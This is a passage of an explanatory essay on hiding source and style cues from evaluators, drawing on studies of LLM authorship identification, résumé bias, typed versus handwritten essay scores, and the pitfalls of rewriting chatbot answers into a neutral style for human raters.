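The result also depends heavily on who the wrong candidates are. Gloire and Mitra measured how often the true author was in the smallest group of candidates to which the model gave at least half of its confidence. When the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, this group averaged 1.82 people and included the true author 84% of the time. When a second database supplied wrong candidates from the same field, the group grew to 2.78 people and included the author about 51% of the time, compared with 56% for a random group of that size. The model could evidently match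 a paper to a research area, but this test gives little reason to think that it could use an abstract to tell close colleagues apart.

Models can also recognize habits of style in longer passages. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported informal tests of this in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author of 125 words from an unpublished column. It also identified her as the author of a school progress report and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. Other companies' models named different writers for the column and the progress report, though ChatGPT also identified her as the author of the essay.

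Piper has published a lot, and Claude couldn't identify friends of hers who hadn't. It sometimes named other people from the same online chat group instead, perhaps because friends pick up each other's habits. *Claude knows who you are* reports that the model also identified a much less prominent blogger. The ability may not improve steadily, since one reader in the discussion of *Claude doesn't know who you are* describes a decline from Opus 4.7's performance on a small set of samples.

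A language model can use facts as well as style to identify an anonymous writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had a model extract identifying details from people's posts, search for likely matches and then check the best ones. Given full internet access, their system identified users of the forum Hacker News with high precision, work that would take a human investigator hours. A paper or grant application contains many such details. None of these studies shows how many reviewers use a model in this way.

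Rewriting can make a human author harder to recognize. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined students' posts on course forums. The researchers reduced each post to a summary of its content and a template of its structure, and a language model then rewrote it in the style of similar posts. The rewritten posts were harder to trace to their authors than the originals, even for a model built to identify authors. But the researchers wanted to keep the typical style of a group of students, so they didn't test a single plain style for everyone.

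### Clues to a group in a nameless résumé

An employer can discriminate based on a guess about an applicant's sex or ethnicity, without knowing who the applicant is. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 language models could infer these traits from résumés without names. They took 100 neutral résumés written for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 versions by adding details, such as languages, hobbies and volunteer work, that suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two sexes. The models inferred both traits accurately. Languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped the models infer sex.

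The models in this experiment also favored résumés whose details suggested the applicant was a Chinese or white man, and asking the models to explain their choices sometimes made the bias worse. The researchers chose those details to signal an applicant's group, so ordinary résumés may reveal less.

A model that writes or polishes a résumé can add clues of its own. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues had language models write German résumés from 30 real but anonymous job-matching profiles. They paired each profile with 40 names, so the same qualifications appeared under men's and women's names and under German and Turkish ones. They then deleted the names, replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, and trained a simple classifier on the remaining words.

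The classifier identified the sex suggested by the deleted name in 82.5% of résumés written by ChatGPT, 87.7% of those written by Gemini and 67% of those written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. All three models used *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, more often in résumés for women. For men, ChatGPT more often used a word with separate male and female forms. The researchers had merged those two forms into one, but the choice between that word and *Fachkraft*, which means nearly the same thing, was still visible.

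The same method found almost no trace of ethnicity, with accuracy between 50% and 52% for the three models. The German profiles contained no clues about ethnicity for the writing model to repeat, so this doesn't contradict Tan's result. The classifier results also don't show that a recruiter would notice how often *Fachkraft* appears, because a classifier can use differences that no human reader sees. Leininger and colleagues caution that a recoverable clue is not evidence of discrimination.

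### Recognizing which model wrote an answer

Model answers contain even stronger clues to their source. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on 1,000 more. It named the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

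The researchers then altered the answers to find out where the clues were, training a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier saw | Right chatbot |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting marks only, with the text replaced | 73.1% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
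| Answers summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Formatting alone reveals a lot about which chatbot wrote an answer, because chatbots differ in how often they use headings, lists and bold type. Vocabulary reveals more. For example, ChatGPT more often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude more often wrote "according to" and "based on".

Paraphrasing reduced the classifier's margin over chance only from 77 points to 71, while summarizing reduced it by about half. Since a different model had done the rewriting, Sun and colleagues infer that the chatbots differ in content as well as wording. For instance, one may give more background while another keeps to the main points.

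These results are relevant to output neutralization, although the paraphrasing prompt asked only for the same meaning, not a fixed plain style. A stricter rewriter might remove more clues from the wording. But if the facts in an answer reveal its source, a rewriter can hide the source only by changing the content raters are supposed to judge. Because Sun and colleagues retrained the classifier each time, the 91.4% measures how much information about the source survived paraphrasing. Someone who had learned only the chatbots' original styles would probably do worse.

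The chatbots date from 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current models. Similar models are also harder to tell apart. A classifier identifying which of four sizes of the same Qwen model wrote an answer was right 59.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. It could barely distinguish answers one model produced under different sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks words.

### What people recognize

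A human rater hasn't studied 50,000 labeled answers. Sun and colleagues didn't test people, and most research on human recognition tests an easier task, telling whether a person or a machine wrote the text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 language researchers judged nearly 9,000 examples in nine languages, usually by picking the human text from a pair of one human and one machine text. Their accuracy averaged 87.6%, but ranged from about 50% on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles to 100% on some news stories.

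The judges were experts reading texts in their native languages, so ordinary raters would probably do worse. The experts noticed that machine texts had fewer concrete details, missed cultural nuances and followed a more uniform structure, often with bullet points and bold type. When the researchers prompted the models to avoid such habits, the experts' accuracy fell to 72.5% on a slightly smaller set of texts. People therefore recognize machine texts partly by their presentation, which a rewriter could change, but missing details are part of the content.

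Wang and colleagues also asked ten annotators which texts they preferred. Overall, the annotators chose the human text about half the time. They generally favored it when they could easily tell which text was human, as with Chinese questions and answers. When this was harder, as with Russian and Arabic summaries, they preferred the machine text in at least two-thirds of cases. Among the three people who judged Russian news, the one who recognized every human text preferred human writing, while the two who were less accurate preferred the machine's.

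Wang and colleagues suggest that people have a social bias toward writing they know to be human. That is plausible, but the study didn't show anyone the same text with and without its source. A reader may recognize a machine essay by its vagueness and dislike it for being vague, without any bias about the source. The easily recognized texts also differed from the others in language and subject. In one exception to the preference for human writing, three of four annotators preferred the machine's answers to emotional questions in Chinese, partly because some of the human answers were unkind.

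### When a correct guess matters to a rater

Raters who never see model names can still be swayed by the source of an answer, but only if they can tell the two sources apart. If one model wrote both answers, the rater has no source to favor, and any remaining difference in style is a problem of presentation. Recognizing the source can matter more when raters compare two companies' chatbots, or a chatbot and a human writer.

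The rater must also have an opinion about the source and let it influence the choice. A loyal user of one chatbot may pick its answer because it looks familiar. Another rater may have learned that one chatbot is usually right about medicine and trust it when unsure, which is statistical discrimination applied to models. Neither rater needs to know the chatbot's name if they can recognize its style, such as always starting with a summary, and remember how it did last time.

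In the w, h, c model, suppose a rater recognizes a source in 30% of comparisons and lets it decide one in five of those. The cue weight for the source is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. If picking the favored source is right 45% of the time and the rater's own check is right 65% of the time, removing the cue raises accuracy by 0.06 × (0.65 − 0.45), or 1.2 percentage points. The gain was 8 points in the earlier example, which had the same accuracies but a cue weight of 0.4 for presentation.

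A small preference can matter if many raters share it. In a hypothetical contest between two chatbots, moving 2% of the choices to the other chatbot turns a 51 to 49 win into a 49 to 51 loss. LLM judges may need a separate check, since a model can judge a contest it is in and might recognize its own answers.

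## How writing style and appearance sway evaluators who do not know the source

Reviewers who don't know who wrote a proposal still read the applicant's words, and they may prefer some ways of writing to others. If men and women tend to write differently, such a preference can lower women's scores even when nobody guesses an applicant's sex.

Julian Kolev, Yuly Fuentes-Medel and Fiona Murray describe a likely case in *Is Blinded Review Enough?* (2019). They studied 6,794 proposals that US-based researchers sent to a Gates Foundation program for early-stage global health ideas. Reviewers didn't see the applicants' names, yet they gave women's proposals significantly lower scores. Differences in topic, reviewers and applicants' earlier records did not explain the gap. When Kolev and his coauthors adjusted for the words in the titles and descriptions, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

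Reviewers preferred proposals that used broad words, which turn up at similar rates across topics. Men used these words more often, while women more often used narrow words, which are common in proposals on some topics and rare in others. The wording that raised scores did not predict better results later, and women's scientific output rose more than men's after they won a grant.

Reviewers therefore seem to have given the wording too much weight. But the evidence is correlational, because nobody rewrote the same proposal in broad and narrow words. Word choice may reflect something else reviewers noticed, such as how widely an idea could apply.

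### The same essay in handwriting and in type

Exam researchers have run the kind of experiment missing here, giving markers the same words in a different form. In the early 1990s the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces many American exams, was preparing to offer a test for new teachers both on computer and on paper. *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay If Others Word Process* (Farnum, Fowles and colleagues, 1992) examined whether offering both versions would be fair. Later researchers usually cite the study under another author's name, Donald Powers, and the date of its journal version, 1994.

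According to Education Week (1994), 32 students each wrote one essay by hand and another on a computer. Typists then typed up the handwritten essays, keeping every spelling and grammatical error, and transcribers copied the computer-written ones by hand. Trained readers who didn't know the purpose of the study scored all the versions.

Typing up the handwritten essays lowered their average score significantly, while copying the typed essays by hand raised theirs slightly. The researchers had expected the typed versions to score higher, because earlier studies had found that neat handwriting earned better marks than messy handwriting, and type is neater than either.

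In *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores* (2004), Michael Russell and Wei Tao also found that raters gave schoolchildren's essays lower scores when they were typed. They took 172 handwritten essays from a Massachusetts state test and had them typed, errors included. Two raters marked each version for ideas and for correct English, giving a total between 4 and 20. No rater saw the same essay twice. The typed versions scored 2.0 points lower in grade 4, 2.2 in grade 8 and 1.4 in grade 10.

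In a second study, *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores* (2004), they used another 60 grade 8 essays and added two versions, one in a script font that looked like handwriting and one in ordinary type with the spelling corrected. They also gave four new raters extra training about the effect.

| Version of the same 60 essays | Average total |
|---|---|
| Original handwriting | 15.30 |
| Ordinary type | 14.02 |
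| Type in a script font | 15.75 |
| Ordinary type, spelling corrected | 14.83 |
| Original handwriting, raters with extra training | 15.07 |
| Ordinary type, raters with extra training | 15.22 |

Ordinary type lowered an essay's score by 1.28 points, with a standard error of 0.49. It reduced the marks for both ideas and correct English, although the ideas were the same.

Copying an essay might also lower its score. Wolfe, Bolton and colleagues found in *A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays from a Standardized Writing Assessment* that transcribed papers scored lower than the originals, whether the student had first handwritten or typed them. But Russell and Tao's script version was also a transcription, and it scored at least as well as the original handwriting. Copying therefore can't explain their result, and the appearance of ordinary type must have mattered.

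### Why type cost marks

The ETS team suggested that typed essays looked shorter, and that readers could see crossings-out and other signs of revision only in the handwritten ones. The length explanation hasn't held up well. When Russell and Tao double-spaced the typed essays to make them look longer, the scores did not improve significantly, and in grade 10 they fell slightly.

Mistakes are also easier to see in type. Two readers marked every error they noticed in 30 essays, each reading half of them in handwriting and the other half in type. They noticed an average of 4.7 spelling mistakes per handwritten essay and 8.2 per typed essay. They also found about four times as many confusing passages in type, although the handwritten and typed versions contained the same sentences.

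In the second study, correcting the spelling recovered about three-fifths of the points lost in the switch from handwriting to ordinary type. More visible spelling mistakes probably account for less than three-fifths of the loss, because the correction also removed mistakes that raters could already see in the handwriting, so something else must also have lowered the scores.

Raters gave two further explanations in interviews. Pupils usually write a rough draft by hand and type the final version, so several raters had to keep reminding themselves that the typed essays were not finished work. Four raters felt a stronger connection to writers whose handwriting they could see, and one took crossings-out as a sign that the student had "really tried hard".

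These accounts are plausible, but no rater had reported using different standards until the interviewers described the effect and asked what might cause it. The script font doesn't establish the cause either, because it may have made raters feel closer to the student, lowered their expectations or made the spelling mistakes harder to see.

### What a common format does to the marks

An exam board could type up every handwritten essay without changing the words. This would remove any clue to the writer's identity in the handwriting, and no student would gain from choosing to type or write by hand. The marks would still not be neutral, however. If the pass mark stayed the same, students near it could fail because their essays had been typed.

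The Massachusetts test shows how this might happen. The sample essays that raters used as a guide to each mark were handwritten, so raters were comparing typed work with handwritten samples. Typed samples might have helped, though neither study tested this.

Typing could lower some students' scores more than others', whereas a uniform loss of points would leave the order of the essays unchanged. In Russell and Tao's data, readers noticed about 57% as many spelling mistakes in handwriting as in type. Suppose a reader would notice 2 mistakes in one student's typed essay and 12 in another's. In handwriting, the reader would notice about 1 and 7. Typing the essays would increase the difference from about 6 noticed mistakes to 10, and a marker who takes off points for each one would push the two students' scores further apart.

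Typing can make spelling errors easier to notice. This gives the marker better evidence if the exam tests spelling, but it could bias the marking of a history exam by making an irrelevant difference between students more prominent. Russell and Tao's overall results show no clear sign that typing makes such differences more prominent, since it increased the spread of scores in grade 4 but not in grades 8 or 10.

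Typing up a handwritten essay is different from composing it on a computer. Russell and Tao describe an earlier study of students who were used to writing on computers, in which 67% reached the passing level on a computer and 30% on paper. For such students, the advantage of composing on a computer can easily outweigh the points they lose because markers score typed essays lower.

### Training markers to discount appearance

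An exam board can also try to change how markers read essays. The ETS team told a new set of readers about the effect and asked them to apply the same standards to both formats. The gap between the scores of handwritten and typed essays fell by about 25%. These readers also saw the typed essays double-spaced, so the training may not explain the whole reduction. Farnum and colleagues judged the remaining effect too small to change many decisions about who qualified as a teacher, but advised ETS to keep monitoring it.

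Five years later, Powers and Farnum (1997), in *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores*, still found that handwritten essays scored slightly higher. Showing the essays on a screen instead of on paper made no difference.

Raters in Russell and Tao's second study received more thorough training. They reviewed the earlier research, saw how length and mistakes looked in handwriting and in type, and scored four essays in both formats before discussing the differences. While marking, they were to keep a mental count of errors and consider what was influencing them before settling on a score. The gap between handwritten and typed essays disappeared, mostly because these raters gave typed essays higher marks rather than marking handwritten ones more strictly.

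This is encouraging, but only four people received the training. If the standard error was about the same as in the first experiment, typed essays could still have been losing up to 0.8 points. The trained raters also didn't agree more closely. The two trained raters gave the same total to 27% of handwritten essays, compared with 47% for untrained raters.

Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011) write in *It Is More Than Just the Message* that Russell and Tao's extra training eliminated the effect and that the ETS study reported similar findings, but the ETS report describes only the 25% reduction. They also observe that ordinary training in using a marking scheme did not remove the effect in any study they reviewed, and this claim is better supported.

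### How large the effects are

In a meta-analysis, Graham, Harris and Hebert found 17 papers in which markers scored the same or closely matched writing in different forms, and they averaged the results. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. The last column shows where an essay that would otherwise be at the 50th percentile would end up if scores follow a bell curve.

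| Feature of the essay | Studies | Average effect | 95% range | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less legible handwriting, school students | 5 | −1.03 | −1.29 to −0.76 | 15th |
| Less legible handwriting, college students | 4 | −0.39 | −0.75 to −0.04 | 35th |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 | −0.56 to −0.20 | 35th |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 | −0.77 to −0.36 | 29th |
| Type instead of handwriting | 7 | −0.48 | −0.64 to −0.32 | 32nd |

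These effects are large for features that are often irrelevant to what the marker is supposed to judge. In most of the studies of handwriting, spelling and grammar, the researchers had asked markers to score the content.

However, the narrow ranges make the estimates look more general than they are. In many of the studies of handwriting and errors, dozens of markers scored different versions of only one or two essays. Such a study can measure precisely how markers respond to those essays, but not how they would respond to others. The handwriting results also differed more than chance would explain, and one study of a college essay found no penalty for misspelling 13% of the words.

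Markers also differ in how much handwriting sways them. In a 1972 study, markers with neat handwriting gave lower marks to messy work, while those with messy handwriting did not. Another study found that the effect of handwriting depended on what markers knew about the student's earlier achievement, so source and presentation can influence a judgment together. Graham and colleagues recommend both hiding students' names and training markers about presentation.

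They also suggest typing every paper and correcting all the errors before anyone marks it, as researchers often do in their own studies. This works well if the marks are for knowledge of a subject, but if they are for writing, correcting the errors removes part of the work being judged.

### Picking winners from silent video

Chia-Jung Tsay found that people judging music may rely more on what they see than on what they hear, though most people would say that music is all in the sound. In *Sight over Sound in the Judgment of Music Performance* (2013), she played people clips, some only six seconds long, of the top three finalists in international classical competitions and asked them to pick the winner.

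People who only heard the clips were right about a quarter of the time, slightly worse than the 33% they would get by guessing. People who watched silent video were right about half the time. With both sound and video, accuracy was close to chance. Professional musicians showed the same pattern as novices, although nearly all of them considered sound the most important evidence.

When Tsay reduced the video to moving outlines, people still did better than chance, which suggests that movement was an important cue. The full video also showed the musicians' looks, so viewers could have been responding to those too.

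Samuel Mehr, Daniel Scannell and Ellen Winner reproduced Tsay's result in 2018 but concluded that it has "limited interpretability". The competition juries had seen the finalists as well as heard them, so if gestures swayed a jury, a viewer of silent video could pick its winner without identifying the best musician. Finalists are also close in ability, and a jury hears far more than six seconds of each one. Tsay's result is good evidence that visible cues can predict a jury's decision, but it doesn't show that a jury hearing the full performances would choose worse musicians if a screen hid the players.

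### Cover letters as evidence of effort

Evaluators can also learn something true from presentation that is hard to find out in other ways. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how this can happen even if the presentation itself has no value. If good workers can produce an impressive signal more easily than weak ones, more of them will do so, and an employer can learn something from it. The signal stays reliable only as long as producing it takes weak workers more effort than it is worth to them.

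In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to such a signal when language models let people produce it with almost no effort. They used data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a short written proposal and a price. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024.

The researchers had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18. Most of the score depended on how well the worker had tailored the proposal to the job, for example by showing that they understood the task. The rest depended on general features such as relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone. A proposal got no credit for tailoring if the worker had pasted in nearly the same text they used for another job.

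| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help a worker as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of finishing the job with five stars, per extra point | +1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

Before ChatGPT, a better proposal was a sign of more effort. Galdin and Silbert measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half. When the same worker spent longer on an application, the proposal tended to be better. Workers who spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After the researchers controlled for this time, the link between better proposals and good work shrank by about 41%.

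Employers were willing to pay more for tailoring, but their willingness to pay more for the general features, including clear English, was not significantly different from zero. In the experiment with immigrants' cover letters described earlier, by contrast, fluent language nearly doubled callbacks. The results may differ because a client buying a small piece of code cares less about how the worker writes.

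In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points in 2024, and those that took longer tended to score lower. Workers who spent more time on their applications still did better on the job, but employers could no longer identify them from their proposals.

The proposals' scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer predicted who would do good work. Employers seem to have noticed quickly. Before ChatGPT, scoring three points higher was associated with a 30% to 40% higher chance of being hired. After the platform introduced its tool, that difference fell to about 10%.

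In the w, h, c model, h was probably above c before AI for an employer who knew little else about the applicants, so hiding the tailoring would have made hiring less accurate. AI then pushed h towards chance, and an employer who still relied on tailoring would have done better to ignore it.

Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT, then simulated it without the written signal to estimate who would lose. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they did badly when employers had little except price to judge by. The platform's reputation scores and other visible facts explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so they couldn't replace the proposals.

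The able workers who needed the most pay lost the most, and their hiring fell by 24%. Average pay fell by 5%, and workers as a group were 4% worse off even though they no longer had to spend time writing. Employers were slightly better off, because the lower pay more than made up for the weaker workers they hired.

These losses come from a simulation, and nobody has observed them in the real market. Galdin and Silbert also inferred ability from workers' prices and effort because they couldn't measure it directly. In practice, proposals still had some influence in 2024. Employers could also look for new evidence, for example by giving a worker a short paid trial, but the simulation does not allow this.

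## How a model answer is rewritten into a neutral style, and what the rewriting damages

The typists who copied students' essays for researchers kept every spelling mistake. A language model that rewrites an answer in a plain style is meant to change the wording, but it may accidentally change the substance too. Developers might accept that risk because hiding only the model's name leaves the answer's presentation visible, and raters may still recognize the model from it. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), nine physicians graded answers from five systems. The researchers didn't mask the systems because the structure of each one's answers made it easy to identify.

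### From stripping bold type to listing claims

| Treatment | What it removes | What it leaves | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip the formatting marks | Headings, bold type, bullets | Wording, tone, order, most of the length | Tables, numbered steps, code |
| Match the length | The advantage of looking thorough | Tone and layout | Conditions and details in the longer answer |
| Paraphrase both answers into one house style | Tone, layout, favorite phrases | The claims, usually in the same order | Stated confidence, caveats, technical terms |
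| Reduce each answer to a list of claims | Nearly all of the style | The claims and how many there are | Advice, and the reasoning that links the claims |

A short script can strip formatting without changing any words, so this treatment is the easiest to check. Matching length is riskier. Bharadwaj and colleagues told a model to make answers shorter but "change nothing else", which no model can do literally, since a shorter answer has to leave something out. In *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026), a model rewrote math problems before solving them. When it compressed them too much, it removed quantities or conditions needed to solve them, and some correct answers became incorrect. This happened less often when the prompt told the model to keep the original phrasing and not shorten the problem.

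In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could still tell who had contributed an idea once the style was gone. They applied the two heaviest treatments to sentences from peer reviews that language models had written or polished. GPT-4o first rewrote each sentence without first-person phrases, emphatic adjectives or hedges such as "may", which cut the share of sentences with a hedge from 23.9% to 0.5%. A second pass then reduced each sentence to its core claim. For example, the instructions turn a suggestion to add ablations (tests that remove part of a system to see what it contributes) into a statement that the paper has none. This keeps the observation but drops the advice, which could also happen to an answer that tells someone to see a doctor.

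Even ordinary paraphrasing can add content. Zou and colleagues had three models paraphrase human reviews, and GPT-4o judged that 2% to 7% of the new sentences went partly beyond the original. By their first count, another 6% to 9% had no basis in the original. That figure is doubtful, because such sentences make up only 0.1% to 0.2% of the paraphrased sentences in the final dataset.

If two answers differ by only a word or a phrase, which is rare for longer answers, a developer can avoid most of these problems by putting each into the same sentence. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes a prompt that does this and also has the model check that the two versions are identical apart from the answer.

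### The procedure, step by step

A developer who chooses the house style could proceed as follows.

1. Write the style rule. It should set the tone, layout and order of the answer, and list what the rewriter must not change. The paraphrasing prompt in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) is a good start, since it requires the model to keep all names, numbers and dates and forbids new facts. A rule for answers should also protect negations, conditions and warnings.
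2. Choose a rewriter that produced neither answer. A model may leave its own phrasing almost untouched while reworking its competitor's. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used a third model in this way, which reduced LLM judges' preference for their own answers without eliminating it.
3. Rewrite both answers with the same instructions, even if one is already plain. Do this separately, so that facts can't pass from one answer to the other.
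4. Compare each rewrite with its original in both directions. Every claim in the original should appear in the rewrite, and every claim in the rewrite should appear in the original.
5. Reject any rewrite that fails and try again from the original. If it keeps failing, drop the pair and record which model's answer caused the problem. If one model's answers fail more often, dropping them could bias the comparison.
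6. Store the originals with the ratings. An auditor will need them, and so will a developer who wants to train a reward model on text that looks like what users see.

The reason for rewriting both answers comes from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which used rewrites to measure how a reward model responds to a single attribute, such as positive sentiment. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it was asked to change, so comparing an original with its rewrite would also have measured the effect of the typos. *RATE* therefore had the model rewrite the rewrite to restore the original sentiment, and compared the two rewritten versions, neither of which had typos. The unwanted changes cancel out only if they are about the same whichever way the sentiment is changed. The same caution applies to a pair of answers, because a rewriter that tidies both may still improve the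 messier one more.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives a working example of the comparison in step 4. A language model broke mathematical proofs into small modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, so that a checker could examine them one at a time. The model could then compare the new version with the original, list the discrepancies and fix them, repeating this for a set number of rounds or until it found none. The difficulty, as in neutral rewriting, is that the new version has to keep the original's mistakes. If the model corrects them, the checker will approve a proof that was wrong in the original.

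### One question, two answers

Suppose a user asks whether cranberry juice can cure a bladder infection. There is some evidence that cranberry helps prevent repeat infections in some women, but it doesn't cure an infection that has already started.

| Version | Answer A, confident and wrong | Answer B, hedged and right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | **Absolutely!** Cranberry juice cures bladder infections by flushing out the bacteria. Drink three glasses a day and yours will be gone within a week! | I'm not a doctor, but I don't think so. It may help some women avoid repeat infections, but it probably won't cure one you already have, and you may need antibiotics. If you get a fever or back pain, see a doctor quickly. |
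| Neutral, confidence kept | Cranberry juice cures bladder infections by flushing out the bacteria. Three glasses a day will clear an infection within a week. | Cranberry juice probably does not cure an existing bladder infection, which may need antibiotics. It may help some women avoid repeat infections. Anyone with a fever or back pain should see a doctor quickly. |
| Neutral, confidence flattened | Same as above | Cranberry juice does not cure an existing bladder infection, which needs antibiotics. It helps some women avoid repeat infections. Anyone with a fever or back pain should see a doctor quickly. |
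| Failed rewrite | Cranberry juice may help prevent bladder infections but does not cure them. | Cranberry juice does not cure a bladder infection, which needs antibiotics. |

In the failed version, the rewriter has corrected answer A and dropped the warning from answer B. A rater could reasonably prefer A, and the developer would then reward the model that wrote A for a claim the rewriter added.

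The two successful versions differ only in how they treat "may" and "probably", which no style rule can remove as mere tone.

### How rewriting changes certainty

Language models often change how certain a text sounds even when nobody asks them to. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. One report named a lung disease as a possible explanation for what a scan showed, and a model's paraphrase presented it as the explanation. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted the pair as unchanged if the two verdicts were opposite.

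| What the models rewrote | Share in which certainty changed, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Scientific sentences, paraphrased | 37.5% to 64.0% |
| Scientific sentences, rewritten as news | 44.3% to 75.3% |
| Radiology sentences, paraphrased | 24.3% to 38.3% |
| Radiology sentences, simplified for patients | 12.5% to 26.8% |
| Claims in whole scientific abstracts | 15.0% to 24.8% |
| Sentences in whole radiology reports | 2.0% to 5.0% |

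In the single-sentence tasks, most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Llama 3.3 was an exception in radiology, where it lowered certainty more often than it raised it. Four of the five models raised the certainty of the least certain scientific sentences in 50% to 75% of cases. A rewriter is therefore likely to make a hedged answer sound more certain.

To check the judge, Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to compare 240 of the sentence pairs. Agreement among the participants was weak, about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts correlated at 0.47 with the average human view, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant. The judge therefore seems at least as reliable as one person, but many of the changes it counted are probably too slight for raters to agree on. The tilt toward certainty is harder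 to explain as error, since random errors should fall about equally in both directions. The figures for whole documents are more relevant to model answers, which usually run to several sentences, but the researchers have not checked the document version of the method against human judgments.

Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. When paraphrasing radiology sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of them, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 29.1%. Setting the models to always choose the most likely next word made the problem worse. Repeated paraphrasing can also make it worse. Haiku raised certainty in 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and in 40% after five, so a failed rewrite should start again from the original.

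Better instructions help somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve certainty, the average share of paraphrased scientific sentences whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty also became about equally common. That balance would help a developer who only wants to compare two models' average scores, but when a rater chooses between two particular answers, either one can still sound more or less certain than the original.

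### Whether to keep, flatten or separate confidence

If the neutral style keeps each answer's stated confidence, answer A loses its "Absolutely" but still sounds more certain than answer B. *Relying on the Unreliable* suggests that raters could still rate B lower for its hedges and might even like A better without the emphasis.

Flattening makes the two answers sound equally certain by changing what answer B claims. If the evidence for preventing infections is mixed, "helps" is an overstatement, and a careful rater could mark B down for a claim the original answer didn't make. Training on these ratings also doesn't teach the model to express doubt, because an answer gets the same rating whether the model wrote "is" or "may".

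A developer could instead show the flattened claims first and ask which answer is more accurate. The rater would then see how confident each answer had been, on a fixed scale such as "certain", "probable" and "possible", and say whether that confidence was justified. For factual questions this looks better than the other two options, because the rater judges each claim separately from the confidence attached to it. But it takes longer, and someone has to decide where "may" belongs on the scale. The weak agreement among Belem's participants suggests that those labels would be noisy. Some claims, such as "doctors disagree about this", are also about uncertainty itself and cannot be flattened. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement.

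### Corrections, repairs and lost caveats

A model that could answer the question correctly may fix mistakes in the answer it is rewriting. In *LLMs Are Zero-Shot Context-Aware Simultaneous Translators* (2024), speech recognition software had turned "Hezbollah" into "his bala", and Llama 3 restored the name as it translated. That correction is right in a translation, but a neutral rewriter should leave mistakes in so that the rater can see them.

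Such corrections may be fairly rare. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had nine models turn short lists of facts into sentences, with false names or dates in some of the lists. An LLM judge rated how faithful the sentences were to the lists from 1 to 5, and sentences based on false lists scored only 0.05 points lower than those based on true ones. Clear corrections did occur, as when one model was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote 1620, the real year. Telling the models to treat every listed fact as authoritative did not reduce the gap.

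If a rewriter corrected the wrong answer in 5% of pairs and raters chose at random in those pairs, own-check accuracy, c, would fall only from 0.65 to about 0.64. But the false facts in this experiment were random substitutions and often absurd. A model may treat the plausible mistakes in a real answer differently.

Rewriting can also add missing reasoning. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* reports that successful rewrites of math problems often spelled out a condition or relationship that the solver had overlooked. A rewriter that did the same to a muddled answer would make it look better argued than it was, even if every fact stayed the same.

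An edit can also damage a sound argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, reversed the student's reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready but dropped the "perhaps".

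Abdulhai and colleagues also report large shifts in meaning across all the essays. They base this on embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that similar texts have similar numbers. This evidence is weaker than the example because embeddings respond to style as well as content, and because the models had also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which invited changes beyond grammar.

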